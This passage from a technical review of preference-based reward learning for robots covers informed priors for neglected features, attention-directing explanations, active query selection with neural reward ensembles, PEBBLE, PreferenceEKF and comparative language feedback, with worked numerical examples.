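Merker, Walker and Bobu's earlier *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) expresses this problem by giving each feature $l$ its own attention weight $\beta_l$. The probability that the teacher demonstrates a trajectory $\xi$ is then

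$$P(\xi \mid w, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_l \beta_l\, w_l\, \Phi_l(\xi)\Big)$$

If $\beta_l$ is zero, the demonstrations are equally probable whatever the reward weight $w_l$ is, so they contain no information about it. Most methods assume a single $\beta$ for all features and treat the scattered distances as evidence of a low weight. With these methods, the robot can also infer a preference from a coincidence. If the shortest route happens to run close to the bystander, the robot may infer that the teacher wants it to stay close.

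### Sorting the features

The method sorts the features into three groups: well taught, underspecified (relevant to the task but neglected in the demonstrations) and irrelevant.

Merker and colleagues used a language model to identify the irrelevant features. They gave GPT-5.2 a description of the task and the full list of features, asked it ten times about each feature whether a typical person would consider it necessary, and took the majority answer.

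The robot separates the other two groups by how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. Someone deliberately keeping clear of the laptop will do so by a similar margin each time, so a large variance suggests that the demonstrator ignored the feature. What counts as large depends on the feature, so in an earlier study Merker and colleagues simulated demonstrators who attended to every possible subset of the features, with 20 demonstrations for each subset. From each set of 20, they repeatedly drew ten and computed the variance of every feature. This gives two reference distributions of variance for each feature, one for demonstrators who attended to it and one for those who ignored it.

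The robot then calculates, for each possible set of neglected features, how probable the observed variances would be if exactly that set had been neglected. It keeps the most probable set. Four features have 16 subsets and eight have 256, which is one reason to remove irrelevant features first.

### Correcting the starting belief

The robot first uses the demonstrations to compute its belief about the weights in the usual way, and summarises that belief as a Gaussian with a mean and a *precision* (the inverse of the variance, so a high precision means a narrow belief). It then edits this Gaussian group by group.

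| Feature group | Mean weight | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | As inferred from the demonstrations | As inferred from the demonstrations |
| Underspecified | 0 | 0, so the belief is flat |
| Irrelevant | 0 | $c_l\,\tau$, so the belief is concentrated near zero |

Here $\tau$ is the median precision among the well-taught features, and $c_l$ is the share of the language model's ten votes that labeled the feature irrelevant. If all ten did, the robot is about as sure that the feature doesn't matter as it is about a typical well-taught weight. The edit also removes any correlation between the groups. Merker and colleagues call the result the *informed prior*.

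Suppose there are two features, distance to the laptop and distance to the bystander. The laptop weight is known to be 0.6, and the bystander weight is either +0.8 (the teacher wants distance) or −0.8 (the teacher wants the arm close). The true weight is +0.8, but the demonstrations happened to pass near the bystander, so the robot assigns +0.8 a probability of only 10%. The informed prior resets this to 50%.

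The robot now shows two paths that are equally far from the laptop, with path A two units farther from the bystander. A teacher who wants distance from the bystander picks A 83% of the time, and one who wants closeness picks it 17% of the time. If the teacher picks A, the probability that they want distance rises from 50% to 83% under the informed prior, but only from 10% to 35% under the original prior. A second identical answer, if independent of the first, raises these probabilities to 96% and 73%.

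The correction also changes which questions the robot asks. This comparison has an information gain of 0.35 bits under the informed prior, against 0.13 under the uncorrected belief, which already assigns fairly high probability to the wrong answer. The robot therefore asks about the bystander sooner, even with the usual selection rule.

### Telling the teacher where to look

*Here's What I've Learned* (2022) points out that questions that are informative for the robot may seem arbitrary or misleading to the person answering. The teacher's attention is also limited, and in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) models an answer as depending on the difference in return multiplied by an attention factor. When attention is low, the information in each answer is proportional to the square of that factor, so halving attention means the robot needs about four times as many answers. Xing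 adds that choosing better questions cannot compensate for low attention if the choice doesn't affect attention.

Merker and colleagues' second device addresses this directly. Before the comparisons, the robot tells the teacher which features it is uncertain about and asks them to focus on those. The answer model then becomes

$$P(A \mid w, \beta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_l \beta_l w_l \psi_l}}$$

where $\psi_l$ is the difference between the two paths on feature $l$. Without the explanation, every feature has the same positive $\beta_l$. With it, the underspecified features keep that value and all the others drop to zero, as if the teacher did not see them.

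Suppose path A is again two units farther from the bystander but now three units closer to the laptop. A teacher who weighs both features finds A slightly worse (−1.8 + 1.6 = −0.2) and picks it 45% of the time, even though they care more about the bystander than the laptop. A teacher who ignores the laptop as instructed picks A 83% of the time. Ignoring the laptop raises the comparison's information gain from 0.20 to 0.35 bits, but the answer then provides no information about how much laptop clearance the teacher would give up for the bystander.

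### Results with a simulated teacher

Merker and colleagues tested both devices in two simulated scenes with a seven-joint arm. In one, the arm carries a coffee cup past a laptop and a person. In the other, it carries a pointed utensil past a stove and a person, below an overhead rack. Each scene has four relevant features and four irrelevant objects, such as an apple or a sponge. For each scene, the researchers chose 5,000 random pairs of start and end points and bent the path between each pair in ten ways, which produced 50,000 trajectories. They set aside a fifth of these for testing.

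A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of the relevant features, then answered comparisons. The score was the average true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest, scaled by the range of true rewards in the test set. Combining the two scenes with every choice of ignored features gave 20 configurations, each run five times.

Averaged over all configurations, the informed prior scored 13.0% higher after five questions, and 11.3% higher after ten, than the standard method, which uses the uncorrected demonstration belief and chooses questions by information gain. The paper's headline figure of 30.8% is the largest gap in any configuration, measured after four questions in the stove scene when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and the direction of the utensil.

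In the other comparisons, correcting only the irrelevant features helped, but less than the full correction. Summarising the belief as a Gaussian without correcting it did worse than the standard method, so the improvement comes from the corrections. A variant that kept the uncorrected belief but chose questions specifically about the underspecified features also learned more slowly than the informed prior, so asking about the right features is evidently not enough when the robot starts with a confident mistake about them.

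The explanations helped less in simulation. When the demonstrations had neglected two features, adding explanations to the informed prior made little difference. With one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. Performance declined because the weight vector's length is limited to 1. Consistent answers about the bystander raise the bystander weight, and once it reaches 0.95, the laptop weight can be no more than 0.31, even though none of the answers concerned the laptop.

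After asking ten questions in simulation, Merker and colleagues also ran the learned rewards on a real arm carrying a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. When the demonstrations had not accounted for distance to the cat, the standard method's best paths brought the knife substantially closer to the cat than the informed prior's did. When the demonstrations had not accounted for the blade's direction, the methods performed similarly, partly because the available paths varied so widely in direction that informative comparisons were easy to find.

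### Results with people

Twelve people took part in the user study, which used the coffee scene. Each participant worked under four conditions, with or without the informed prior and with or without the explanation. In each condition, they answered ten comparisons for a task where the demonstrations had neglected the laptop and ten for a task where they had neglected the person, which made 80 answers per participant. Participants watched the paths in simulation, and the robot updated its belief after every answer.

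Both devices significantly improved the learned reward after ten answers (p < 0.001 for each). Their effect sizes were very high, with a partial eta squared of 0.92 for the informed prior and 0.87 for the explanation. This measure is the variation due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. The two devices were about equally helpful when used alone, and together they improved the reward by more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002, effect size 0.58).

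That last result is surprising because, in the simulations, adding explanations to the standard method eventually made it perform worse. One possible reason is that the simulated teacher always weighed every feature correctly, so directing its attention could only remove information. People have trouble weighing four features at once, so an explanation may help them more than the lost information hurts. The user study also stopped after ten answers, before much of the decline seen in the simulations could appear.

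With explanations, participants found the comparisons easier and better understood what the comparisons were for. Their workload ratings fell from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale. They did not feel significantly more able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings showed no significant preference among the four versions. They reported far less physical effort than a separate group who had given corrective demonstrations by hand (3.8 against 31.7), but the difference in overall workload was not significant.

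The large effect sizes should be interpreted cautiously. A simulated demonstrator, not the participants, supplied one fixed set of demonstrations per task, so everyone began from the same flawed belief. This removes a source of variation found in real deployments. The researchers also told participants what to care about, including staying away from the laptop and the person, and showed them three good paths before each combination. The score therefore measures how well people can convey a reward they have been given, which is easier than working out their own.

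### If the sorting is wrong

The robot received the correct sorting of the features in the user study, and also in the part of the earlier study where people were asked for further demonstrations. So neither study shows how well the variance test works on demonstrations by real people, who may be less consistent than the simulated demonstrators used to build the reference distributions.

If the robot wrongly classes a well-taught feature as underspecified, the only harm is that it discards a good estimate and needs extra questions to relearn it. Merker and colleagues saw this in the coffee scene, where the informed prior initially did worse than a version given the correct sorting of features.

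The opposite mistake is more serious. If all the demonstrations run along the far side of the table, the distance to the bystander hardly varies, and the test may class it as well taught. The robot then keeps its misleading estimate with full confidence. If it also uses explanations, it directs the teacher's attention elsewhere and sets this feature's $\beta_l$ to zero, so no later answer can correct the estimate directly. Merker and colleagues suggest updating the sorting as answers come in, but have not tried it.

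A similar problem arises when the language model labels a relevant feature irrelevant. The prompt makes this more likely because it asks about a *typical* person and instructs the model to label a feature irrelevant if its importance is unclear. In the kitchen scene, distance to a mug counts as irrelevant, which is reasonable unless the mug is an heirloom. Such personal preferences are a large part of the reason for asking a particular owner.

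The model's vote gives little protection. A feature that loses by six votes to four still gets 60% of the full precision, so the belief around zero is only 29% wider than after a unanimous vote. Ten answers from one model to the same prompt also measure how consistent the model is, not whether it is right. The earlier study proposes a simple safeguard as future work, which is to name the uncertain features and ask the teacher whether they matter. Asking about the features that the model has rejected as well would take a few yes-or-no answers and would reveal that the heirloom matters.

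### If the explanation changes the answers

The robot assumes that a teacher who hears the explanation ignores every feature except the one it names. Some participants were reluctant to do this. One liked balancing the features, and another was unsure how much priority to give the named feature. In the two-feature example, a teacher who wants the arm far from the bystander but still takes the laptop into account picks path B 55% of the time. The robot interprets B as a sign that the teacher wants the arm near the bystander, and its probability that the teacher wants distance falls from 50% to 17%. On average, more questions like this one would move the robot's belief further in the wrong direction.

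The earlier study shows how much depends on this assumption. Its 12 participants gave extra demonstrations after the robot named the feature it was unsure about. These demonstrations improved the learned reward when the algorithm assumed that people had focused on that feature, but made it worse when the algorithm treated all features alike. When the algorithm also assumed this focus in demonstrations given without an explanation, the differences between the conditions were no longer significant, so much of the benefit may have come from how the algorithm interpreted the demonstrations. The newer user study has the same ambiguity because it changed the explanation and the answer model together.

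People also interpreted the explanation in two ways. When the robot said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some participants kept as far away as possible, while others moved closer to demonstrate a safe working distance. They differed even though the researchers had told everyone beforehand that the arm should stay away from electronics. An owner at home would not get these instructions. Merker and colleagues suggest showing people the intended behaviour alongside the name of the feature.

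Even small changes in wording can affect answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people the scoring rules of a simple delivery game and then varied only the question. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes", instead of which one people preferred, moved their answers slightly but significantly towards the summed reward within each clip. In a version with random teleportation, a question meant to make people judge a clip by its expected outcome significantly shifted their answers towards judging the quality of the decisions instead. Each group had only nine or ten people, but the rules, and so the true reward, were the same for everyone.

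An explanation could also draw too much of the teacher's attention to the feature it mentions. According to *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, attention amplifies whatever evidence the framing of a task makes relevant. A teacher who has just heard about the bystander may therefore give distance from the bystander more influence than they would in everyday use. The robot cannot detect this from the answers, because they depend on the product of attention and weight, and doubling either has the same effect. It could then take long detours around people, or pass too close to the laptop to avoid them.

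Xing shows that uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose three behaviours A, B and C have true returns of 2, 1 and 0. People prefer A to B and A to C only 52% of the time, because the differences are hard to notice, but they prefer B to C 62% of the time. The majority is right about each pair, yet a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these answers ranks B above A, because the strong preference for B over C raises B's score more than the two slight preferences for A raise A's. Collecting more answers of the same kind would not fix the error.

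Measuring more than the teacher's choice could help. Xing analysed 31,854 comparisons in which 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices contained almost no information about the size of the difference, but their response times contained some (0.035 bits per trial), because people took longer when the difference was small. A robot's interface could record response times without extra effort from the teacher, though nobody has yet shown that they help when people judge robot paths. Merker and colleagues propose widening the teacher's attention again once the neglected features are clearer, so that later answers also cover the trade-offs. They leave open when to do this and whether changing the instructions halfway through would confuse people.

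## Rewards learned by neural networks: does choosing the questions still pay?

In the coffee example, the reward was a weighted sum of listed quantities that might matter, such as the robot's distance to the laptop. For many movements, nobody can write such a list. People recognise a good backflip, but few could name the quantities that should determine its score. The reward model can instead be a neural network that computes a reward for each step from the robot's raw state, such as its joint angles and speeds. A network can represent far more preferences than a weighted sum, but it also has thousands of parameters to learn, and most of the studies below used hundreds or thousands of answers.

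When a neural network learns the reward, choosing questions carefully has helped less reliably in tests on simulated robots than it did with hand-written features. Chosen questions clearly worked better than random ones on a difficult walking task, made little difference on easier tasks, and sometimes gave worse results. Changing what the robot does before and between the questions has helped more consistently.

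### Disagreement among networks

Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that a neural-network reward could be learned from a practical number of comparisons. Their reward model is an *ensemble* of three networks. Each network trains on its own random resample of the answers, in which some answers appear several times and others not at all. The algorithm rescales the three outputs and averages them to get the reward.

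The ensemble also selects the questions. The algorithm draws ten times as many random pairs of segments as it needs, and each network predicts the teacher's answer to every pair. The algorithm then gives the teacher the pairs on which the predictions vary most. The predictions should agree on pairs where the earlier answers have already taught the networks what the teacher prefers, so disagreement suggests that there is more to learn.

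On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human answers were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning on the true reward. At three to five seconds each, that many answers take 35 to 58 minutes. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were better. People were told to prefer segments in which Ant stood upright, which apparently made the learned reward easier to train on. The human results are less certain than the simulated ones, because each comes from a single run and one of the researchers gave the answers for two of the tasks.

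Christiano and colleagues also removed a hidden source of supervision. The standard versions of these tasks end a run when the robot falls over, which gives the learning algorithm evidence that falling matters without anyone answering a question. The researchers replaced this rule with a penalty that the reward model had to learn from the comparisons.

Christiano and colleagues compared choosing questions by the networks' disagreement with choosing them at random, using 700 simulated answers per robot task and five runs of each. In some tasks, the questions chosen by disagreement gave worse results. The researchers wanted to choose questions by the expected value of the information in an answer, and they describe their rule as a crude approximation to that. One possible cause of the worse results is that the networks disagree most about strange movements that the robot will rarely make again,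 so the answers improve the reward model where it matters least.

Asking all the questions at the start of training was also harmful. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, and the policy learned to exploit what was missing. In Pong, one such policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

### Exploring first and reusing experience

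Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, changed the training around the questions. Since comparisons of an untrained robot's random movements convey so little, PEBBLE lets the robot explore for 10,000 steps before anyone answers a question. During this phase, the robot earns an *intrinsic reward* for reaching states unlike those it has already visited:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

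Here $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest state to $s$ among the states stored so far. The reward is −2.3 if that neighbour is 0.1 units away and 0.7 if it is 2 units away. The robot learns to spread out over the states it can reach, so the first clips show varied movements that a person can tell apart.

Rounds of questions then alternate with policy training as usual, and the reward model is again an ensemble of three networks. PEBBLE differs most from the 2017 method in how it trains the policy. Christiano and colleagues used *on-policy* algorithms, which learn from the current policy's latest experience and then discard it. This wastes data but copes well with a reward that keeps changing. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic, an *off-policy* algorithm that stores every step the robot takes and learns from it repeatedly. The stored steps carry rewards from earlier versions of the reward model, and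 training on this mixture can be unstable. PEBBLE solves this problem by *relabelling* the stored steps, which means recomputing their rewards after each update of the reward model. Relabelling takes some computing time but requires no new movement by the robot and no new answers.

Exploration mainly reduces the number of answers needed, because it makes the early ones more informative. Off-policy learning mainly reduces robot time, and relabelling makes it workable. These effects are connected, because a policy that improves in fewer steps also reaches behaviour worth asking about sooner. Lee and colleagues added the components one at a time on a four-legged walking task, using 1,400 answers. Relabelling improved performance significantly, and exploration improved it further. Exploration also helped the on-policy method on two of three walking and running tasks.

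With 1,400 answers from a simulated teacher, PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward on all three of these tasks. An updated version of the 2017 method, trained with up to 2,100 answers, did not match its own on-policy algorithm trained on the true reward. Each method is compared with its own algorithm trained on the true reward so that PEBBLE's faster learning algorithm does not count in its favor. On six simulated manipulation tasks, PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward.

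Manipulation took far more feedback, however. In the later *B-Pref* tests, Lee and colleagues gave PEBBLE budgets of 10,000 and 20,000 answers for pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. At the speed of the 2017 contractors, a person would take 8 to 14 hours to give 10,000 answers. Researchers who use a simulated teacher don't have to keep the budget within what a person could meet.

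People did use PEBBLE to teach simulated robots some simpler behaviours with very few answers. A one-legged robot learned a backflip from 50 answers, and a four-legged one learned to wave a front leg from 200. In 2017, a similar one-legged robot had needed 900 answers to learn repeated backflips. The comparison is rough, because in both studies the researchers gave the answers themselves and judged the results by watching.

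In another test, a simulated two-legged robot got the maximum score under its hand-written reward while walking on only one leg. With 200 human answers, it learned to use both. A simulated teacher working from the original reward could not have corrected this, because walking on one leg already earned the maximum score.

### Chosen questions against random ones

PEBBLE usually chooses questions by *entropy*, which favours pairs where the predicted chance of either answer is close to 50%. Like volume removal, entropy does not distinguish informative pairs from pairs of equally good segments. Disagreement among the networks and information gain both distinguish them. The table shows the scores for three pairs.

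| Three networks' predictions that the teacher picks A | Entropy of the average prediction | Variance among the networks | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 1 bit | 0 | 0 bits |
| 90%, 50%, 10% | 1 bit | 0.107 | 0.35 bits |
| 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.47 bits | 0 | 0 bits |

Entropy ranks the first two pairs equally, although the networks all already predict even odds for the first. None of the three measures would select the last pair, even if all three networks' predictions for it are wrong.

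Entropy did better in practice than this suggests. Lee and colleagues found that entropy and disagreement both beat random selection on the four-legged walking task, but neither did on a two-legged walker or a running robot called Cheetah.

*B-Pref* examined the four-legged task more closely, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 simulated answers and ten runs of each method. Entropy and disagreement again performed best. Lee and colleagues also tried *coverage*, which selects pairs that differ as much as possible from one another. It did no better than random selection and slowed the process.

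That is surprising, because spreading out the questions worked well for Bıyık and Sadigh's driving batches. The likely explanation is how each study measured difference. Bıyık and Sadigh compared pairs by hand-written features that a designer had picked because they mattered to the reward. The coverage rule in *B-Pref* compares raw states, so two clips can count as very different just because the robot's legs are at different points in the same stride.

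Lee and colleagues also counted how often their simulated teacher declared a tie, which it did when two segments' returns differed by less than a tenth of the current policy's average return over a segment of that length. Choosing pairs by entropy or disagreement produced more ties than the other rules but still led to better policies. A tie barely changes a reward model that already predicts 50%, so under the entropy rule most of the benefit probably came from pairs that were not ties.

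This may not carry over fully to human teachers. The program detects every near-tie, but a person shown two almost equal clips may pick one at random, and the algorithm would treat that guess as a preference. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues found that people answer more easily when the rule for selecting questions accounts for what they can tell apart. Selecting questions by entropy does not account for this.

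*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result for choosing questions. Its method trains a robot for several teachers who want different things, such as speed and low effort, and fits a separate reward model for each teacher. On a version of Cheetah with two simulated teachers, the paper compares random selection with picking the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed. Over five runs, the uncertain pairs were consistently but only slightly better.

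| Study | Simulated task | Selection rule | Result against random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Robot tasks and Atari games | Disagreement | Worse in some tasks |
| Lee and colleagues, *PEBBLE* | Four-legged walking | Entropy or disagreement | Better |
| Lee and colleagues, *PEBBLE* | Two-legged walking, Cheetah | Entropy or disagreement | No extra gain |
| Lee and colleagues, *B-Pref* | Four-legged walking | Entropy or disagreement | Better |
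| Lee and colleagues, *B-Pref* | Four-legged walking | Coverage | No better |
| Adikari and colleagues | Cheetah, two teachers | Entropy | Slightly better |

The results since 2017 conflict less than they appear to, because the strong results for active selection all come from four-legged walking and the weak ones come from easier tasks. On an easy task, random questions may already cover most of what the reward model needs, so a better rule for choosing them would add little. However, one hard task is too few to establish this explanation, which also doesn't account for why choosing questions by disagreement did harm in 2017. Every answer in the table also came from a program rather than a person.

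### How much each question shows

Adikari and colleagues conclude from the LEMUR tests that the length of the segments matters significantly more than which segments are compared. They tested segments of 50 steps, 35 steps and a single step, with 300 answers per teacher. The robot learned faster at first with the shorter segments, but its progress levelled off after about 200,000 training steps. With 50-step segments, it kept improving and eventually did better than with the shorter ones.

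This advice is useful if the budget is a number of answers, but less clearly right if the budget is human time, because longer clips take longer to watch. Christiano and colleagues had found that the reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer grew in proportion to the length of the clip. Christiano and colleagues therefore used the shortest clips for which time grew this way, which were one to two seconds long. Making clips much longer may take as much human time as asking more questions.

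The number of answers also understates how much information LEMUR receives. In its standard version, each simulated answer applies to a particular trade-off between the underlying goals, such as 60% speed and 40% low effort, and the algorithm is given these percentages. Adikari and colleagues tested how much this mattered by replacing the reward model with an ordinary ensemble that does not use them. The robot still learned to serve both teachers, though somewhat less well and less consistently.

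They also tested their method with two people, again members of the research team. Each gave 200 answers comparing pairs of 50-step clips in under half an hour, an average of less than nine seconds each. The resulting policy combined the fast bounding one of them wanted with the calmer movement the other preferred. The test did not compare chosen questions with random ones.

### Asking about what the robot does now

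Disagreement and entropy both measure uncertainty about the reward, but much of that uncertainty may concern behaviour the policy no longer produces. For example, suppose a four-legged robot has learned to stand, but its stored clips still include some of it rolling on its back. The reward model's predictions about which way of rolling is better may be very uncertain. The teacher's answer would reduce that uncertainty, but it would not help the robot to walk.

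*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that this mismatch wastes a lot of feedback. It proposes taking questions mainly from the policy's recent behaviour, so that the reward model becomes accurate where the policy is currently learning. The argument resembles the one for learning only the reward differences that change how a car drives. It could also explain why choosing uncertain pairs from a large store of old experience sometimes helps so little.

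The Pong result supports the argument, since a reward model trained only on early behaviour failed once the policy had changed. LEMUR, by Adikari and colleagues, is a partial counterexample. It draws all its questions, throughout training, from the initial exploration phase, yet the Cheetah robot still achieved over 90% of the return that the same algorithm reached with the true reward. A one-legged hopping robot achieved 81% to 87% in the standard setting.

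The difference probably comes from the quality of the early behaviour. The 2017 test took its early questions from a policy that had barely begun to learn, whereas LEMUR's robot had already spent 100,000 steps on Cheetah seeking out new states. Broad exploration can include many of the movements that a later policy will use, but it is less likely to include a long and precise sequence, such as picking up a bag by its edge, because searching only for new states does little to make a robot complete one.

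Asking only about current behaviour can also hide faults, as the training layout did with the Fetch arm's reward. If the policy never goes near a person, no question will be asked about doing so. Asking about a mixture of recent and older behaviour would guard against this, though some of the answers would not improve the current policy.

### Estimating uncertainty in a large network

The rules discussed so far are also limited by how well they measure uncertainty. With four hand-written features, an algorithm can draw 1,000 weight vectors from its belief and average over them. A network with 17 measurements as input and two hidden layers of 64 units has 5,377 parameters. A Gaussian belief over them requires a table with 29 million entries, one for each pair of parameters. The table grows with the square of the number of parameters, so it soon becomes too large to use.

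An ensemble represents the belief with a few trained networks instead of a table. But three or five networks are a small sample of all those that would fit the answers, and the algorithm has to train each one. *Dropout* takes less computation because it uses a single network. It switches off random parts of that network and treats the resulting variation as uncertainty, but researchers disagree about how well this works.

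*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) introduces PreferenceEKF, which keeps a full Gaussian belief but only over a small part of the parameter space. The method relies on evidence that a network can usually solve a task by adjusting far fewer numbers than it has parameters.

The method begins by training the whole network on a small set of answers and recording how the parameters change along the way. A standard matrix calculation, singular value decomposition, then finds the 200 directions that account for most of this movement. From then on, the parameters $\theta$ can change only along these directions:

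$$\theta(z) = A z + \theta_*$$

The vector $z$ contains 200 numbers, which $A$ converts into changes to the full set of parameters. $\theta_*$ is the network at the end of the initial training. The belief is a Gaussian over $z$ with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, which has 40,000 entries instead of 29 million. To choose a question, the algorithm samples 100 values of $z$, turns each into a complete network, and uses the networks' predictions to calculate the information gain.

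After each answer, an *extended Kalman filter* updates the belief. Engineers commonly use such filters to track a moving object from noisy measurements. Here the unknown position is $z$, and each answer is a measurement. Let $p$ be the predicted probability of A at the current mean, and let $g$ be the rate at which $p$ changes along each direction. The filter treats this relationship as a straight line near the mean, with $V$ as the assumed noise in an answer. Leaving out a small term that lets the belief widen over time, the update is

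$$K = \frac{\Sigma g}{g^\top \Sigma g + V}, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \mu + K(y-p), \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow \Sigma - K g^\top \Sigma$$

where $y$ is 1 if the teacher picks A and 0 otherwise. Suppose there is only one direction, with mean 0 and variance 1, and that $p$ is 0.7, $g$ is 0.4 and $V$ is 0.21. Then $K$ is 1.08. If the teacher picks A, as expected, the mean moves by 0.32. If the teacher picks B, it moves by 0.76 in the opposite direction. The variance falls to 0.57 in both cases.

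A surprising answer moves PreferenceEKF's estimate further than an expected one does, but both leave the algorithm equally confident. This is a weakness when the surprise means the model is wrong. PreferenceEKF is faster than the other methods because each update uses only the newest answer, while they retrain on every answer so far to avoid forgetting the old ones. In the experiments, it was about five times as fast as an ensemble and over 40 times as fast as the slowest alternative.

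### Choosing from stored data

Zhou and Biyik tested their method on 12 datasets of recorded behaviour, covering simulated walking and running, a robot hand twirling a pen, and movement through mazes. Selecting questions from stored data is practical because no robot has to move while the teacher answers. The policy also trains on the stored data, using *offline* reinforcement learning, so the teacher gives all the feedback in one session instead of in rounds throughout training.

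Zhou and Biyik limited each method to 60 questions about pairs of 50-step segments. A simulated teacher answered at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities. They measured how well each reward model predicted answers to new comparisons, with 12 runs per dataset. On average across the datasets, PreferenceEKF did as well as or better than an ensemble, dropout and two other methods. It remained the best when all methods used only five sampled networks, so its advantage does not come simply from drawing more samples.

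PreferenceEKF also matched or beat the other methods when it asked random questions, so some of its advantage comes from how it learns from an answer. Information gain was the only selection rule under which all five methods did at least as well as with random questions. With disagreement or entropy, at least one method did worse, consistent with the harm Christiano and colleagues had seen.

The budget of 60 excludes the answers used for the initial training. Zhou and Biyik report that the method often still learns a good reward model without those answers, using random directions in place of the learned ones. That version is a fairer basis for claims about very small budgets.

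Better reward models did not lead to better policies. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the rewards from each method, the policies performed similarly to one another, and about as well as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. One possible reason is that offline algorithms stay close to the recorded behaviour, so they can learn a reasonable policy from good recordings even if the reward is mediocre. If so, these datasets are a poor test of whether a reward is reliable, and the differences between reward models might only show on a robot that could try behaviour outside the recordings.

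Human annotators were also harder to model than the simulated teacher, and none of the methods predicted new comparisons well when a crowd of them gave the answers. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between the annotators, since a single Gaussian belief suits one person's preferences but not a mixture of several people's. That is plausible, but human answers may also deviate from the Bradley-Terry model, which the simulated teacher followed exactly.

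### Starting from related tasks

A reward model needs fewer answers about a new task if it has already been trained on others. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) train the network on earlier tasks before the teacher answers any questions about the new one. They use *meta-learning*, which looks for starting parameters that can be fitted to any of the earlier tasks in a few training steps on a few answers. If these tasks include opening a door, closing a drawer and pressing a button, the network may already respond to the distance between gripper and object, so the teacher's answers only need to establish which object and which direction.

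The saving in answers depends on how closely the new task resembles the old ones. Suppose all the earlier tasks rewarded moving an object to a target, and the new teacher cares about how firmly the robot grips it. The starting network was not trained to respond to grip force, so fitting the first answers may make it reward certain positions instead, just as the driving reward that lacked a braking feature ended up penalising speed. The count of new answers also excludes the work of supplying answers or a written reward for the earlier tasks.

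PreferenceEKF makes a similar assumption on a smaller scale. Its 200 directions come from the initial answers, and if those answers never involved grip force, there may be no direction along which the network can learn preferences about it. Zhou and Biyik warn that working in the smaller space could lose information and neglect minority preferences. Both methods need fewer answers because they narrow what the network can easily learn, much as a designer does by listing features. A teacher can read the named features on a designer's list and point out what is missing, but nobody can do this with 200 directions in a network's parameters.

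## Richer answers: phrases, named criteria and corrections

The answer to a comparison carries at most one bit of information, however carefully the algorithm chooses the comparison, and the teacher usually knows more than that. For example, a teacher may prefer the second of two attempts to pick up a spoon because the first came too close to a pan, but the reward model has to infer this reason from further comparisons. Some newer systems let the teacher say how a movement should change, or judge two movements on several criteria. Others learn from the moments when a supervisor takes over the controls. A teacher can also attach a reason to an ordinary comparison, mainly to stop the reward from depending on the wrong features.

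A robot should need fewer answers if each one contains more information, but such answers may take longer to give, and the algorithm has to interpret them correctly.

### Saying what should change

Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, show the teacher one trajectory instead of two and ask how it should change. The teacher might type "move farther from the stove". In their kitchen experiment, each phrase asks for more or less of one of three features. If all six requests were equally likely, an answer could carry up to 2.6 bits.

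The robot first has to learn how phrases relate to movements. Before any teacher arrives, the researchers train two neural networks. One turns a trajectory into a list of numbers $\phi$, and the other turns a phrase into a list $\psi$ of the same length. Each training example consists of two trajectories, A and B, and a phrase that describes how B differs from A. "Move faster" fits if B is faster, whether or not anyone would want that. The main part of the loss is

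$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\psi \cdot (\phi_B - \phi_A)\big)$$

which is small when the phrase points in the same direction as the change from A to B. If the product inside the brackets is 1.5, the loss is 0.20. If it is −1.5, the loss is 1.70. The phrase network starts from T5, an existing language model. Adjusting T5 along with the trajectory network, instead of leaving it fixed, raised accuracy on new examples from 76% to 85% in one simulated scene and from 73% to 83% in another.

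In this shared space, the robot applies a phrase by adding it to a trajectory. If $\phi$ represents the trajectory the teacher saw and $\psi$ represents "move farther from the stove", then $\phi + \psi$ represents an imaginary trajectory $\hat\tau$ that is similar but stays farther from the stove.

The reward model draws two conclusions from the phrase. The teacher prefers $\hat\tau$ to the trajectory $\tau$ on the screen. The teacher also chose this phrase over all the others, so the change it describes is probably worth more to them than moving faster, for example. The loss has a term for each conclusion:

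$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\log P(\hat\tau \succ \tau) \;-\; \frac{\delta}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P(\hat\tau \succ \tilde\tau_j)$$

The probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry model. Each $\tilde\tau_j$ is the imaginary result of one of $k$ other phrases, which the algorithm samples from a stored list, and $\delta$ sets the weight of the second term. Suppose the reward model gives the trajectory on screen a return of 0, the more distant version 1 and the faster version 0.8. It then predicts a 73% chance that the teacher prefers more distance to no change, but only a 55% chance that they prefer more distance to more speed. The second prediction is less certain, so the answer gives more information about how distance compares with speed. In simulation, using both terms worked better than using either alone.

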